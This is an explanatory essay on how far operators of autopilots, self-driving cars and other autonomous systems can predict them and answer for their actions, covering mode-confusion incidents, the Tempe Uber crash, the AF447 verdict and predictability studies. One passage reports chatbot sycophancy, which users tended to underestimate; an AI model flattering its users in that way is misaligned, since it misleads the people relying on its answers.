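# Operator responsibility for predicting what complex autonomous systems will do

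## Operators, autonomous systems and the kinds of responsibility

People who fly, drive or supervise autonomous systems are responsible for machines that select some of their own actions. Employers, courts and the public often expect these operators to predict what the machine will do and to step in before it does harm, and may blame or punish those who do not. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how much an operator can foresee and on which of several meanings of "responsible" is intended.

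*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes an incident that illustrates the kind of prediction at stake, taken from a NASA flight simulator study of twenty-two airline crews. One crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed an autopilot function that levels the aircraft at the chosen height, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button that makes the autopilot hold airspeed instead of climb rate. Three seconds later, as the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself into the mode that gradually levels off a climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to request about 4,000 feet per minute, guessing that the aircraft would climb faster and then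 level off. It climbed through 5,000 feet without levelling off. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and stopped the climb at about 5,500.

The level-off function had in fact armed. Rushby and colleagues sketch a mental model (an operator's working picture of how a system behaves) that a pilot might plausibly have held: once armed, the level-off stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. But the real autopilot disarmed the function once it had triggered the rounding-off mode, so a new climb command at that point left nothing to stop the climb. The cockpit display showed the change only a tenth of a second before the captain's hand moved, too late for anyone to read it and hold back. Pilots still have to learn this transition. Barshi (2024), in the magazine *HindSight*, includes altitude capture among the changes of state that airlines work hard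 to teach so that pilots can supervise the automation, and concedes that the effort does not always succeed.

### The parties and the machine

The captain in this story is the operator, the person who directs, supervises or works alongside a system while it is in use. The developer designs and builds the system. The deploying organisation puts it into use, hires and trains the operators and writes their procedures. In airline flying, these are normally a pilot, a manufacturer and an airline. Sometimes one company is both developer and deploying organisation, which matters when people divide up the blame.

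An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses among actions in response to its surroundings without a human command for each one. The autopilot is a modest example, since nobody commanded its change of mode. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, use a stricter definition that requires the capacity to adapt to unforeseen events during operation. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, think the term is a misnomer, because no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation, while even a thermostat looks autonomous if the task is narrow enough.

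Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that people use "autonomy" for two different properties, self-sufficiency (the ability to do a job without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Giving a machine much freedom when it has little competence is over-trust. NASA made the opposite error with its early Mars rovers when it did not fully trust their autonomous capabilities and had a sizeable team of engineers manage them in detail. Even when a machine is both highly capable and free, the people who work with it may not understand it well enough to do so. An operator's foresight matters most in this situation, and making the machine more competent will not necessarily solve the problem.

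### From control to supervision to teamwork

The operator's job has changed as machines have taken over more of the work. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA technical memorandum, traces this change in aviation. The earliest pilots flew with only their own senses. By the 1930s crews considered autopilots essential for long flights, and computers later took over most of the routine navigation. The pilot's role moved from manual control, with high involvement, towards management, with low involvement. The new equipment removed some work but added other work, because pilots now had to program the automation, keep track of its modes and monitor it.

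Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control: a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that dividing up the tasks is not enough when what one party does depends on what the other is doing, over a sustained run of actions. They borrow the linguist Herbert Clark's comparison between a solo and a duet, in which the notes may be the same but a duettist has to plan around the other player. A human-machine team, in this sense, is one or more people and autonomous systems whose tasks depend on each other's actions. Aircraft were already moving this way in 1991. Billings describes the MD-11 airliner, whose software tried in certain phases of flight to infer what the pilots intended and adjusted the aircraft to suit.

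Working together also creates needs that neither party had before. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but the person now needs some way to control where the dog leads. Similarly, a pilot using an autopilot no longer has to hold the aircraft level, but now has to know what the autopilot is about to do.

Johnson and colleagues set out what such a team requires under the headings of observability, predictability and directability. Each applies to both partners, though the machine's side is what concerns an operator:

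- **Observability** means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to the other. It includes the other's ability to notice and interpret the signals.
- **Predictability** means that each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on when planning its own.
- **Directability** means that each party can direct the other's behaviour and take direction in turn, whether through commands or through something subtler such as a warning.

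The captain's autopilot was directable, and the trouble arose because it obeyed the wheel at once. It was observable in principle, but not at the speed the situation demanded. It was not predictable, at least to someone with the simple mental model. A machine can therefore show its state and obey orders and still surprise its operator. Johnson and colleagues ask designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the way the partners depend on each other. They do not ask designers to maximise any of the three, since too much information can be as bad as too little. How to measure "enough" predictability is a separate problem.

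### One accident and four senses of responsibility

When an autonomous system does something unexpected and someone dies, the question of who is responsible is ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, recounted in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety in the sense that it was his job, and for the loss of the ship in the sense that he caused it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to systems that use machine learning. They take for granted the mental capacities that Hart treated as a separate kind of responsibility, and they treat moral responsibility as a kind of its own.

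| Sense | Meaning | Conditions or criteria | Can a machine have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the outcome, though perhaps not the main one | The actor's part was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome | Yes |
| Role | The actor has tasks or duties that come with a job or position | The duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable and not conflict with the actor's other duties | Tasks only |
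| Moral | Others may fairly ask the actor for reasons or, going further, blame the actor | The actor was a cause, could have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences; for blame, the actor also fell short of a duty or standard of care | No |
| Legal liability | The actor must pay compensation or suffer punishment | Generally, for a crime, prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the duty's scope | No |

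A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how far the answers can differ. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that had been driving itself at 45 miles per hour killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental driving software, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, enough time to travel about 110 metres at that speed. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The design ruled out automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about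 one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The many causes include the software's failure to classify Herzberg, the decision to leave emergency braking to a person, Vasquez's inattention and Herzberg's own choice to cross away from a crosswalk. The table's causal test does not rank them, but the safety board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed most of the rest as contributing factors. A reader could easily mistake "probable cause" for a verdict on blame. Porter and colleagues warn against inferring blame from causation alone, because causing an outcome is necessary for blame but not sufficient.

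Role responsibility gives a different list of responsible parties. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over when needed. Uber's was to assess the risks, supervise its operators and guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Arizona's transport department was supposed to oversee such tests. The board found fault with all of them. The software failed at its task but had no duty. Porter and colleagues hold that a role duty should be achievable, and they call it unrealistic to expect an instantaneous takeover. Vasquez could have kept her eyes on the road, but she probably could not have prevented the crash by taking over in the last second.

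Vasquez seems to deserve some blame for Herzberg's death. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reported that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere" on a dimly lit street, whereas the safety board noted that street lighting illuminated the road. Whatever the lighting, she could have left her phone alone, and she did not need to predict the software's inner workings to foresee that a driver who is not looking may miss a pedestrian. But she did not necessarily deserve all the blame. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the actions of both system and operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", meaning a problem at the company.

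Vasquez was the only person held criminally liable. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. Porter and colleagues accept that Vasquez was negligent but cite the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the nearest human absorbs liability for failures that others shared.

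Liability can also fall on the developer and the deploying organisation instead of the operator. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people aboard. The court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, and pointed to known risks that they should have dealt with sooner, including ice in the probes that measure airspeed and inadequate pilot training. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) recounts, so the acquittal depended on causal responsibility. The conviction was not final when the court gave it, and Airbus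 (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation the same day.

### Command in return for predictability

In aviation, Billings set out what an operator may demand in exchange for responsibility. He began from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and noted that US federal regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority to fulfil it. The pilot must therefore be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that do, and this requires being informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because automation fails.

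Automation needs to be predictable because pilots have to monitor it. A pilot detects a failure by comparing what the machine is doing with a mental model of what it normally does. If its normal behaviour is hard to predict, a failure does not stand out. Billings added that the automation should also monitor the pilot, since people fail too, and that each should know what the other intends.

This amounts to a bargain in which the pilot is responsible for the flight and in return gets command of it, with a machine predictable enough for the pilot to exercise that command. Regulation backed the pilot's authority, but Billings offered the predictability requirement only as guidance for designers, buyers and pilots.

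Billings also saw that regular behaviour is not enough if the operator cannot recognise it. Some high-performance aircraft approached their chosen altitude so fast that pilots doubted the automation would stop the climb. The automation was working properly, but pilots who acted on this mistaken doubt and tried to slow the climb disabled the function that would have levelled the aircraft. Billings therefore held that automation must both be predictable and appear predictable. He saw a tension between this requirement and adaptability, because automation that can do more things in more circumstances will be harder to predict, even when it works exactly as specified. Pilots of highly automated aircraft were already asking, "What's it going to do next?"

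Bradshaw and colleagues write that "only people are held responsible for consequences" and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. Porter and colleagues give two reasons for the first claim. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and in their view such a system is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. The claim holds if "people" includes institutions, as the Paris judgment shows it must. A developer can transfer more and more tasks to a machine, and the machine may become less predictable as a result, but no duties transfer to the machine.

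Billings argues that the machine ought to be predictable because the pilot must answer for the flight. This leaves open what happens to the operator's duty to predict when the machine is not predictable. Perhaps the duty shrinks to what an operator can foresee. The criteria of Porter and colleagues suggest this, since they require role duties to be achievable and make foresight a condition of blame. The developer or the deploying organisation might then have to take responsibility for the rest, unless they could not foresee the harm either, in which case there may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Or the operator might keep the full duty and bear the risk of a wrong guess.

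## What it means to predict an autonomous system

Vakil and Hansman's *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (2000) defines predictability as how well an operator can anticipate what a system will do. The less often a system surprises its operator, the more predictable it is. Predictability therefore depends on the operator as well as the system, since an autopilot that surprises a trainee may not surprise an instructor. It also comes in degrees. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, holds that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that one could in theory express the degrees as probabilities.

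An autonomous system can surprise people without malfunctioning. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) treat predictability as the extent to which anyone can say in advance what an AI system will do, and they count correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones among the possible surprises. The pilots in Billings's example doubted that their autopilot would level off, but it was working properly.

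### Reliability, determinism and understandability

Reliability is how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* distinguishes this from predictability, which concerns how the system will perform in a particular circumstance. The difference hardly matters for a pump, because a working pump does only one thing. But a machine that chooses among actions can succeed in many ways, and people cannot tell from its success rate which one it will take.

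A system can be reliable without being predictable. *Responsible AI Symposium*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, discusses the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of drones that coordinate with each other. How the swarm will use its individual drones is probably unpredictable, but this can make it harder to defend against and therefore more reliable at achieving its overall objective. This argument is based on advertised capabilities, not combat results. Conversely, a delivery robot that gets stuck at every kerb above a certain height is unreliable on a street with such kerbs, but anyone who has watched it there for a morning can predict where it will stop.

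People also confuse predictability with determinism. A deterministic program always does the same thing when it starts in the same state and receives the same input. Real-Time's *Predictability*, a page on real-time computing, warns against treating the two as synonyms but still places determinism at the top of the scale of predictability. That is right for someone who knows the program and its state and has time to work through it, but operators are seldom in that position. For example, the standard function SHA-256 converts any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter produces a very different one. Someone who guesses the first digit without doing the whole calculation will be right about half the time.

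A single toss of a fair coin is no harder to predict than the behavior of some deterministic systems, and the average of many tosses is much easier to predict. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. So a random device can be more predictable than a deterministic one when predicting an average.

Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system acts as it does. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect of it, and do so for intelligible reasons. SHA-256 meets only the second demand. Its designers published every step, but no one can guess its output. Conversely, a test driver who has learned that a car always brakes at a certain billboard, but not why, can predict the car well enough on that road but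 will not know what to expect when the advertisement changes.

The ICRC paper uses "predictability" in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out a task, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome. The narrow sense is close to what other writers call understandability. An official who demands "predictable" weapons could mean either, and a manufacturer could provide one without the other.

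### What there is to predict

Even the broad sense of prediction does not specify exactly what the operator should predict. The table lists some candidates, with rough judgements of how well a person can predict each.

| What the operator predicts | A chess engine far stronger than the operator | A self-driving car on test |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Which move it will play: often not | Whether it will brake in the next second: often, on familiar roads |
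| The class of action | Whether it will attack or defend: sometimes | Whether it will slow for a junction: usually |
| The effect | Who will win: almost always | Whether the trip will end safely: usually |
| The limits of behaviour | Whether it will make only legal moves: yes | Whether it will stay below a set speed: yes, if the developer enforced the limit |
| The moment of failure | Which position will expose a weakness: rarely | Which pedestrian it will fail to recognise: rarely |

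*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. This definition applies to anything from one user's query to the direction of the whole field. An operator who works next to a machine may need something much more specific.

A chess engine can be much more predictable in one row of the table than in another. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, points out that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict each of its moves without running the program. (Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this exception with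 the words "without machine aid".) But they knew that it selected moves in order to win, so they could predict the result of a game better than the moves leading to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write the story he had attempted about a superhuman intellect.

A forecast of victory contains more than the forecasts of the individual moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the spectator's probabilities. In any given position, the spectator has the same expectations about either player's next move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that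 the engine has found something good that the spectator missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably just a blunder.

Someone watching a game cannot work through all the ways it could go, so their beliefs about single moves do not settle their beliefs about the result. Similarly, a test of how well operators predict a machine's next action does not measure how well they can predict its effects, and vice versa.

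This kind of confidence has two limits. In a very simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play and can predict the moves too. The more important limit is that the confidence covers only the machine's aim. A spectator who is sure that Deep Blue will win does not know whether it will sacrifice its queen. This is harmless in chess, because the rules limit what the engine can affect, but nothing comparable confines the effects of a swarm of armed drones. Someone may rightly expect the swarm to reach its target without knowing who will be near its path.

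### Which predictions coordination and responsibility require

Holland Michel's UNIDIR study distinguishes technical predictability, or whether a system will perform as consistently as it did in testing or earlier use, from operational predictability, or whether people can anticipate its individual actions in a particular use. Suppose a team sends a drone to map a building that none of them has entered. In tests, the drone has nearly always returned with an accurate map, so its technical predictability is high. Its operator still cannot predict which room it will enter next, because that depends on where the doors are. Further tests in other buildings would make the team more confident in the drone's map but would not help them much in predicting its route.

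Coordination requires operational predictability. If a club player and Deep Blue played on the same side and alternated moves, the forecast that Deep Blue wins its games would not help the player choose a move. The forecast might also stop being true, because a partner who cannot follow the engine's plan is likely to ruin it. Predictability in Johnson and colleagues' sense lets each partner plan around the other. Here, that means the player must know the engine's next move, or at least what kind of move it will be. Some joint work requires less detailed predictions. A soldier walking behind a supply robot has to know when it will stop or turn, but not where it will place each foot.

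What an operator needs to predict depends on what the operator is responsible for. If it is the decision to switch the machine on, the operator needs to forecast the machine's effects and limits. Porter and colleagues make foreseeable consequences a condition of moral responsibility, and one can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the actions that produce it. A commander who cannot predict the path of any single drone may still know that the swarm cannot leave a certain area and that civilians are there, so not knowing the paths would be a weak excuse if civilians were harmed.

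An operator who is responsible for stepping in has to predict when the system will fail, early enough to act. This is much harder than knowing how often it succeeds. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, could foresee the danger of looking away from the road, but she could hardly have foreseen that the software would misjudge this particular pedestrian. An operator cannot predict a specific failure from a machine's success rate, however well established that rate is.

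A good record may also mislead when a machine learns in use. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon that armies have used on several continents without violating the laws of war. A general orders fifty of them into urban combat in the Persian Gulf, one of which has fought in a city before, in the Caucasus. If such weapons adapt to what they encounter, that unit may no longer behave like the other forty-nine. A general who knows this type of weapon very well could still be wrong about what that unit will do.

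### The operator's part and the machine's part

Vakil and Hansman suggest that predictability has two components. One is how well the operator can predict the automation from the information available, which depends on training, competence and experience. The other is how predictable the system would be to a perfect operator, who interprets every instrument correctly and acts on it in the best possible way. If the interface hides some of the system's behaviour or shows it ambiguously, even the perfect operator may be surprised.

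A little mathematics makes the split clearer. Let *o* stand for what the operator can observe and *y* for what the system does next, and score each prediction as right or wrong. The best possible operator always names the action that is most probable given the observation, and on average gets this fraction right:

B = Σ P(o) × max P(y | o)

The sum runs over everything the operator might observe, and the maximum selects the most likely action in each case. If a real operator predicts a fraction A of actions correctly, then 1 − B is the fraction that even the best operator would get wrong, and B − A is the further fraction that this operator gets wrong but the best operator would not. For a coin toss, B is one half. It is also one half for a fully deterministic autopilot with two equally common modes that respond in opposite ways to the same button, if the pilot cannot tell which mode is active.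 Training cannot reduce 1 − B in that case, but a display that shows the active mode could.

Vakil and Hansman wanted a measure that would work even when nobody had a coherent description of the machine's inner structure, which they thought was true of aircraft automation. Measures of software complexity, such as cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program), also tended to leave out the interface. So they tried measuring predictability directly, starting with a system much simpler than an aircraft.

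One study compared two kinds of pocket calculator. An ordinary four-function calculator takes sums in the familiar order, "3 + 5 =". A reverse Polish calculator, which engineers tend to favour, takes the numbers first and the operation afterwards, "3 Enter 5 +". Twenty-two graduate students in science and engineering, 11 for each type, answered questions only about the type they knew best. They had to predict, without using a calculator, what the machine would show after four keystrokes. The researchers left out keys such as the decimal point, limited the reverse Polish machine's memory to two levels, and told the students to assume a cleared calculator each time.

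The students worked through an exhaustive set of four-key sequences, about eighty per calculator, presumably because there are three kinds of key (a digit, an operation, and either equals or Enter) and so 3⁴ = 81 possible patterns. Many were sequences that nobody would type on purpose, such as "= = = 8". Users of reverse Polish calculators predicted 89.8% of the responses correctly, against 80.7% for users of ordinary ones, a difference significant at the 95% level. The ordinary calculators therefore surprised their users nearly twice as often. The two groups' scores on a standard mathematics test did not differ significantly.

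The mistakes clustered on particular sequences, and Vakil and Hansman tentatively identified three causes:

- **Implicit arguments.** An ordinary calculator fills in a number that the user has left out. After "3 0 + =" it adds a zero that nobody typed and shows 30. After "/ 2 0 =" it divides an assumed zero by 20 and shows 0, though some calculators assume a one instead.
- **Operator overloading.** When the user presses two operations in a row on an ordinary calculator, the later one replaces the earlier. "9 × − =" therefore becomes 9 minus nothing, and the answer is 9.
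- **Error management.** This was the largest source of mistakes on the reverse Polish machines. In "6 Enter − Enter" the minus sign causes an error, because there is only one number to work with. Users often did not know what would happen to the 6. In fact the next keystroke clears the error, and the 6 is still there.

The percentages should be read with caution. The study was small, and people who choose reverse Polish calculators may be unusually interested in how calculators work, which a mathematics test would not necessarily detect. The experiment also gave rare and common sequences equal weight, so a person adding up a grocery bill will be surprised far less than 19.3% of the time. For an aircraft, though, equal weighting has some merit, because pilots have had the least chance to learn the rare sequences.

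The result also shows how easily one could misuse the split between operator and machine. Both calculators were deterministic, and the students knew every key pressed since the machine was cleared. A perfect operator who knew the rules would have scored 100% on either type, so by the formula above, all the mistakes fall in the operator's part. But the ordinary calculator's rules for filling in missing numbers caused some of them, and a different design would have avoided those. The actual operator is not necessarily at fault just because a better one would have predicted correctly. The same is true of the captain who overshot 5,000 feet.

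### Predicting AI agents and language models

Researchers have recently asked the same kind of question about AI. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested a program that predicts what an agent will do by writing short computer scripts to explain its past behaviour, and used people's predictions as a benchmark. The agent could walk around a small grid and carry coloured blocks, with six possible actions at each step. After seeing three earlier runs by the same agent, participants watched the first twenty steps of a new run and predicted the next five actions. Twenty-five people did this for runs in which a human controlled the agent. The researchers then repeated the task with agents that followed fixed scripts, such as patrolling the walls.

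When predicting several steps ahead, the best version of the program was right about 52% of the time for the scripted agents and 33% for the human players. Blind guessing among six actions would be right about 17% of the time. On the scripted agents, people's accuracy did not differ significantly from the program's, but with so few participants the test could have missed a real difference. People did better than the program at predicting players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and worse on some repetitive patterns, such as walking in an L-shape. People seem to predict partly by working out what an agent is trying to achieve, much as the chess spectator does. Predicting a few steps ahead was difficult even though these were toy agents with ten simple routines.

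Another experiment, reported in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), tested whether people know how well they can predict a system. Two hundred people studied a simple classifier that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It made systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each participant saw twenty examples, half of them mislabelled, and then predicted how the classifier would label new sentences. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" on a seven-point scale.

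The researchers added random noise to the word scores for two groups of 25 people. Both groups predicted significantly less accurately than people who saw the classifier without noise, but they did not rate it as significantly less predictable. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between how predictable people found the system and how well they predicted it was practically zero (0.05). But in a fuller statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt better able to predict the system were moderately more accurate, and people who trusted it more were less accurate. Highlighting the important words made the system feel more predictable than showing the same information in a bar chart did, but it did not make anyone's predictions more accurate.

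Random noise lowers B, the perfect operator's score, and participants could not have overcome it by studying the system more. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants failed to notice it because they relied on their own reading of each sentence, and so felt that they understood the classifier. This hypothesis fits with a separate study of 200 people, in which the system sorted coloured shapes into arbitrary classes. Those participants had no opinion of their own to rely on, and their ratings did respond to differences in how predictable the system was. If the hypothesis is right, operators should be most wary of their own confidence when a machine does something that they also know how to do, such as driving.

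Mistaken expectations can also lean in one direction. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), about eighty people wrote system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for their own personalised chatbots and predicted how strongly the model would show traits such as empathy or sycophancy. The researchers compared these predictions with patterns of activity inside the model that they associate with each trait. This test is indirect because it does not score the chatbot's replies. Predictions rose and fell with the measurements for all fifteen traits they could analyse, so participants had some idea of what their instructions would do. But they tended to overestimate the desirable traits, and they underestimated sycophancy by about 0.4 standard deviations. An operator with this bias could rank chatbots fairly well by sycophancy and still supervise all of them too loosely.

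## How a more complex system becomes harder to predict

Graduate students can mispredict a pocket calculator, so pilots will sometimes mispredict an autopilot. It is less obvious which kinds of complexity cause these errors. A machine can have more modes, more conditions for switching between them, or more hidden internal state. It can also learn its behaviour from data, change after an update, or share its surroundings with other machines that react to it. Aircraft automation is a good place to start because researchers have measured it and its manuals are at least meant to list its rules.

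### Modes and transitions

A mode is a state in which a given input or event produces a particular kind of behaviour. Vakil and Hansman explain that modes accumulate because engineers add a new controller, which becomes a new mode, when they want an aircraft to do something its existing controllers cannot do, and they usually keep most of the old ones. For example, the Boeing 777 can descend at a set rate measured against the surrounding air, or at a set angle measured against the ground. A pilot who selects one while thinking of the other will get the wrong descent. This may be what happened near Strasbourg in 1992, when the crew of an Airbus A320 apparently wanted a 3.3-degree descent but descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the ground.

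| Aircraft | Vertical and speed modes | Some of the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 727 (1964) | 4 | Holding an altitude, following a radio beam down to the runway |
| Boeing 747 | 10 | Automatic throttle, levelling off at a selected altitude |
| Boeing 757 | 18 | Following a programmed vertical path, protection against stalling and overspeed |
| Boeing 777 (1995) | 20 | Holding an angle of descent, electronic flight controls |

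These counts come from Vakil and Hansman's lists for each aircraft and include a few protective functions that an engineer might not call modes. The number of modes for steering left and right also rose, from 6 on the 727 to 10 on the 757.

The number of possible transitions grows faster than the number of modes. With 4 modes there are at most 4 × 3 = 12 ways to switch from one to another, and with 20 there are at most 20 × 19 = 380. Designers rule out many of these, and pilots rarely see some of the others. In a set of observed 757 airline flights, some transitions that the autopilot allowed never occurred.

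Pilots simplify what they have to remember. Denis Javaux, whose work Vakil and Hansman use, argues that pilots' mental models lose conditions that are nearly always met, because experience never reinforces them. Pilots also apply rules to situations where they don't hold. On advanced Boeing aircraft, pressing a mode's button normally selects that mode, but in the approach mode the autopilot doesn't respond to the buttons until the pilot switches it off. A simplified model may work for years and then fail in an emergency.

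### Counting the paths through a transition

A count of modes leaves out the conditions that decide when the machine will switch. To include them, Vakil and Hansman adapted cyclomatic complexity, the path count that Thomas McCabe introduced for computer programs in 1976. For a diagram of a mode transition, the formula is:

v = e − n + t + 1

Here *e* is the number of arrows, *n* is the number of nodes (modes and conditions) and *t* is the number of end states.

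Take an aircraft that is descending at a set rate. It will level off if the pilot presses the altitude-hold button, or if it gets close to the altitude that the pilot has selected. The button makes it hold its present altitude, whereas the other route makes it hold the selected one. A simplified diagram therefore has five nodes: the descent, two conditions and two end states. Six arrows connect them:

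- two from the descent to the conditions
- two from the conditions back to the descent, for when they are not met
- two from the conditions to the end states, for when they are met

So v = 6 − 5 + 2 + 1 = 4. The four paths are easy to name, since each of the two conditions is either met or not. If the selected-altitude route also required a timer to run out, v would rise to 5. A third condition that gave the aircraft a separate route to one of the same end states would raise it to 6.

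Vakil and Hansman also give a shortcut, which adds the conditions, the extra branches and the end states. Here it gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, which is one too many, because the two formulas agree only when there is a single end state. This matters a little for their main result, since the averages they report match the shortcut's results.

That result comes from an online survey of 93 pilots, who averaged about 10,000 flying hours each. Each pilot named up to three mode transitions they found most complicated. The researchers had detailed enough manuals to score 29 of these. For comparison, they scored 33 typical non-emergency transitions from the 737-300 and 757 manuals.

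| Average per transition | Named as complex (n=29) | Typical (n=33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, as published | 6.45 | 3.91 |
| Conditions | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| Extra branches | 1.62 | 0.67 |
| End states | 1.79 | 1.24 |

The researchers compared transitions on the same aircraft and estimated with 95% confidence that cyclomatic complexity differed by at least 1.4. Using the original formula instead of the shortcut would change the averages to about 5.7 and 3.7, which would narrow the gap to about 2.

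Transitions that pilots find complicated therefore tend to have more paths. But among these transitions, the cyclomatic complexity score showed no relationship with pilots' ratings of how much more complicated each was than two common ones. Vakil and Hansman suspect that this is because they scored the manuals rather than the pilots' mental models. The score also depends on the manual's wording, since one can sometimes rewrite an "and" as an "or" and get a different number. And the survey asked what pilots find complicated, which may differ from what they mispredict.

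### A hidden timer

Some of an autopilot's behavior is not written down in a manual. Vakil and Hansman needed simulator tests to work out the effects of what they call the "linger timer" on the 737. When a pilot changes the selected altitude, a two-second timer starts, and any further change restarts it. The autopilot cannot begin to level off until the timer runs out. The timer presumably stops the aircraft from chasing every altitude that the knob passes through, but no display shows that it is running.

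Suppose a 737 is descending at 4,000 feet per minute towards a selected altitude of 29,000 feet. As it passes 31,000, the pilot turns the knob up to 35,000. What happens next depends on how fast the pilot turns it:

- If the pilot turns it quickly, the aircraft keeps descending, with no selected altitude below to stop it.
- If the pilot turns it very slowly, the aircraft levels off near 31,000 feet.
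- If the speed is in between, the aircraft begins to level off and then goes back to descending at whatever rate it has reached. The descent is shallower, but again there is no selected altitude below to stop it.

The pilot has asked for the same altitude each time. A pilot who knew about the timer could allow for it, but one who looked only at the number in the altitude window would have to guess.

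### The Toulouse crash

On 30 June 1994, an Airbus crew took off from Toulouse in an A330 to test a modified autopilot with a simulated engine failure. According to a French magazine report translated in a pilots' forum thread, *A330 test flight accident in 1994* (Skye Pilot, 2001), the autopilot began in a mode that controls speed and keeps the nose from rising above 25 degrees. But the crew had left the selected altitude at 2,000 feet, and the aircraft was climbing so steeply that the autopilot almost immediately switched to the mode for capturing that altitude. The 25-degree limit did not apply in the new mode.

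As planned, the captain had reduced the left engine to idle. With half its power gone, the aircraft could not sustain such a steep climb, but the autopilot kept raising the nose, eventually to about 32 degrees. The speed fell to 100 knots, 18 below the minimum for controlling the aircraft on one engine, and the aircraft rolled sharply to the left. The captain cut the power on the other engine and regained control, but too close to the ground to prevent a crash that killed all seven people on board.

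The switch followed an ordinary rule, which was to level off when close to the selected altitude. It became dangerous because the crew had used maximum power instead of the lower setting in the test plan, the aircraft's weight was far to the rear, and one engine was idling. The French commission of inquiry held that none of the causes alone would have led to an accident.

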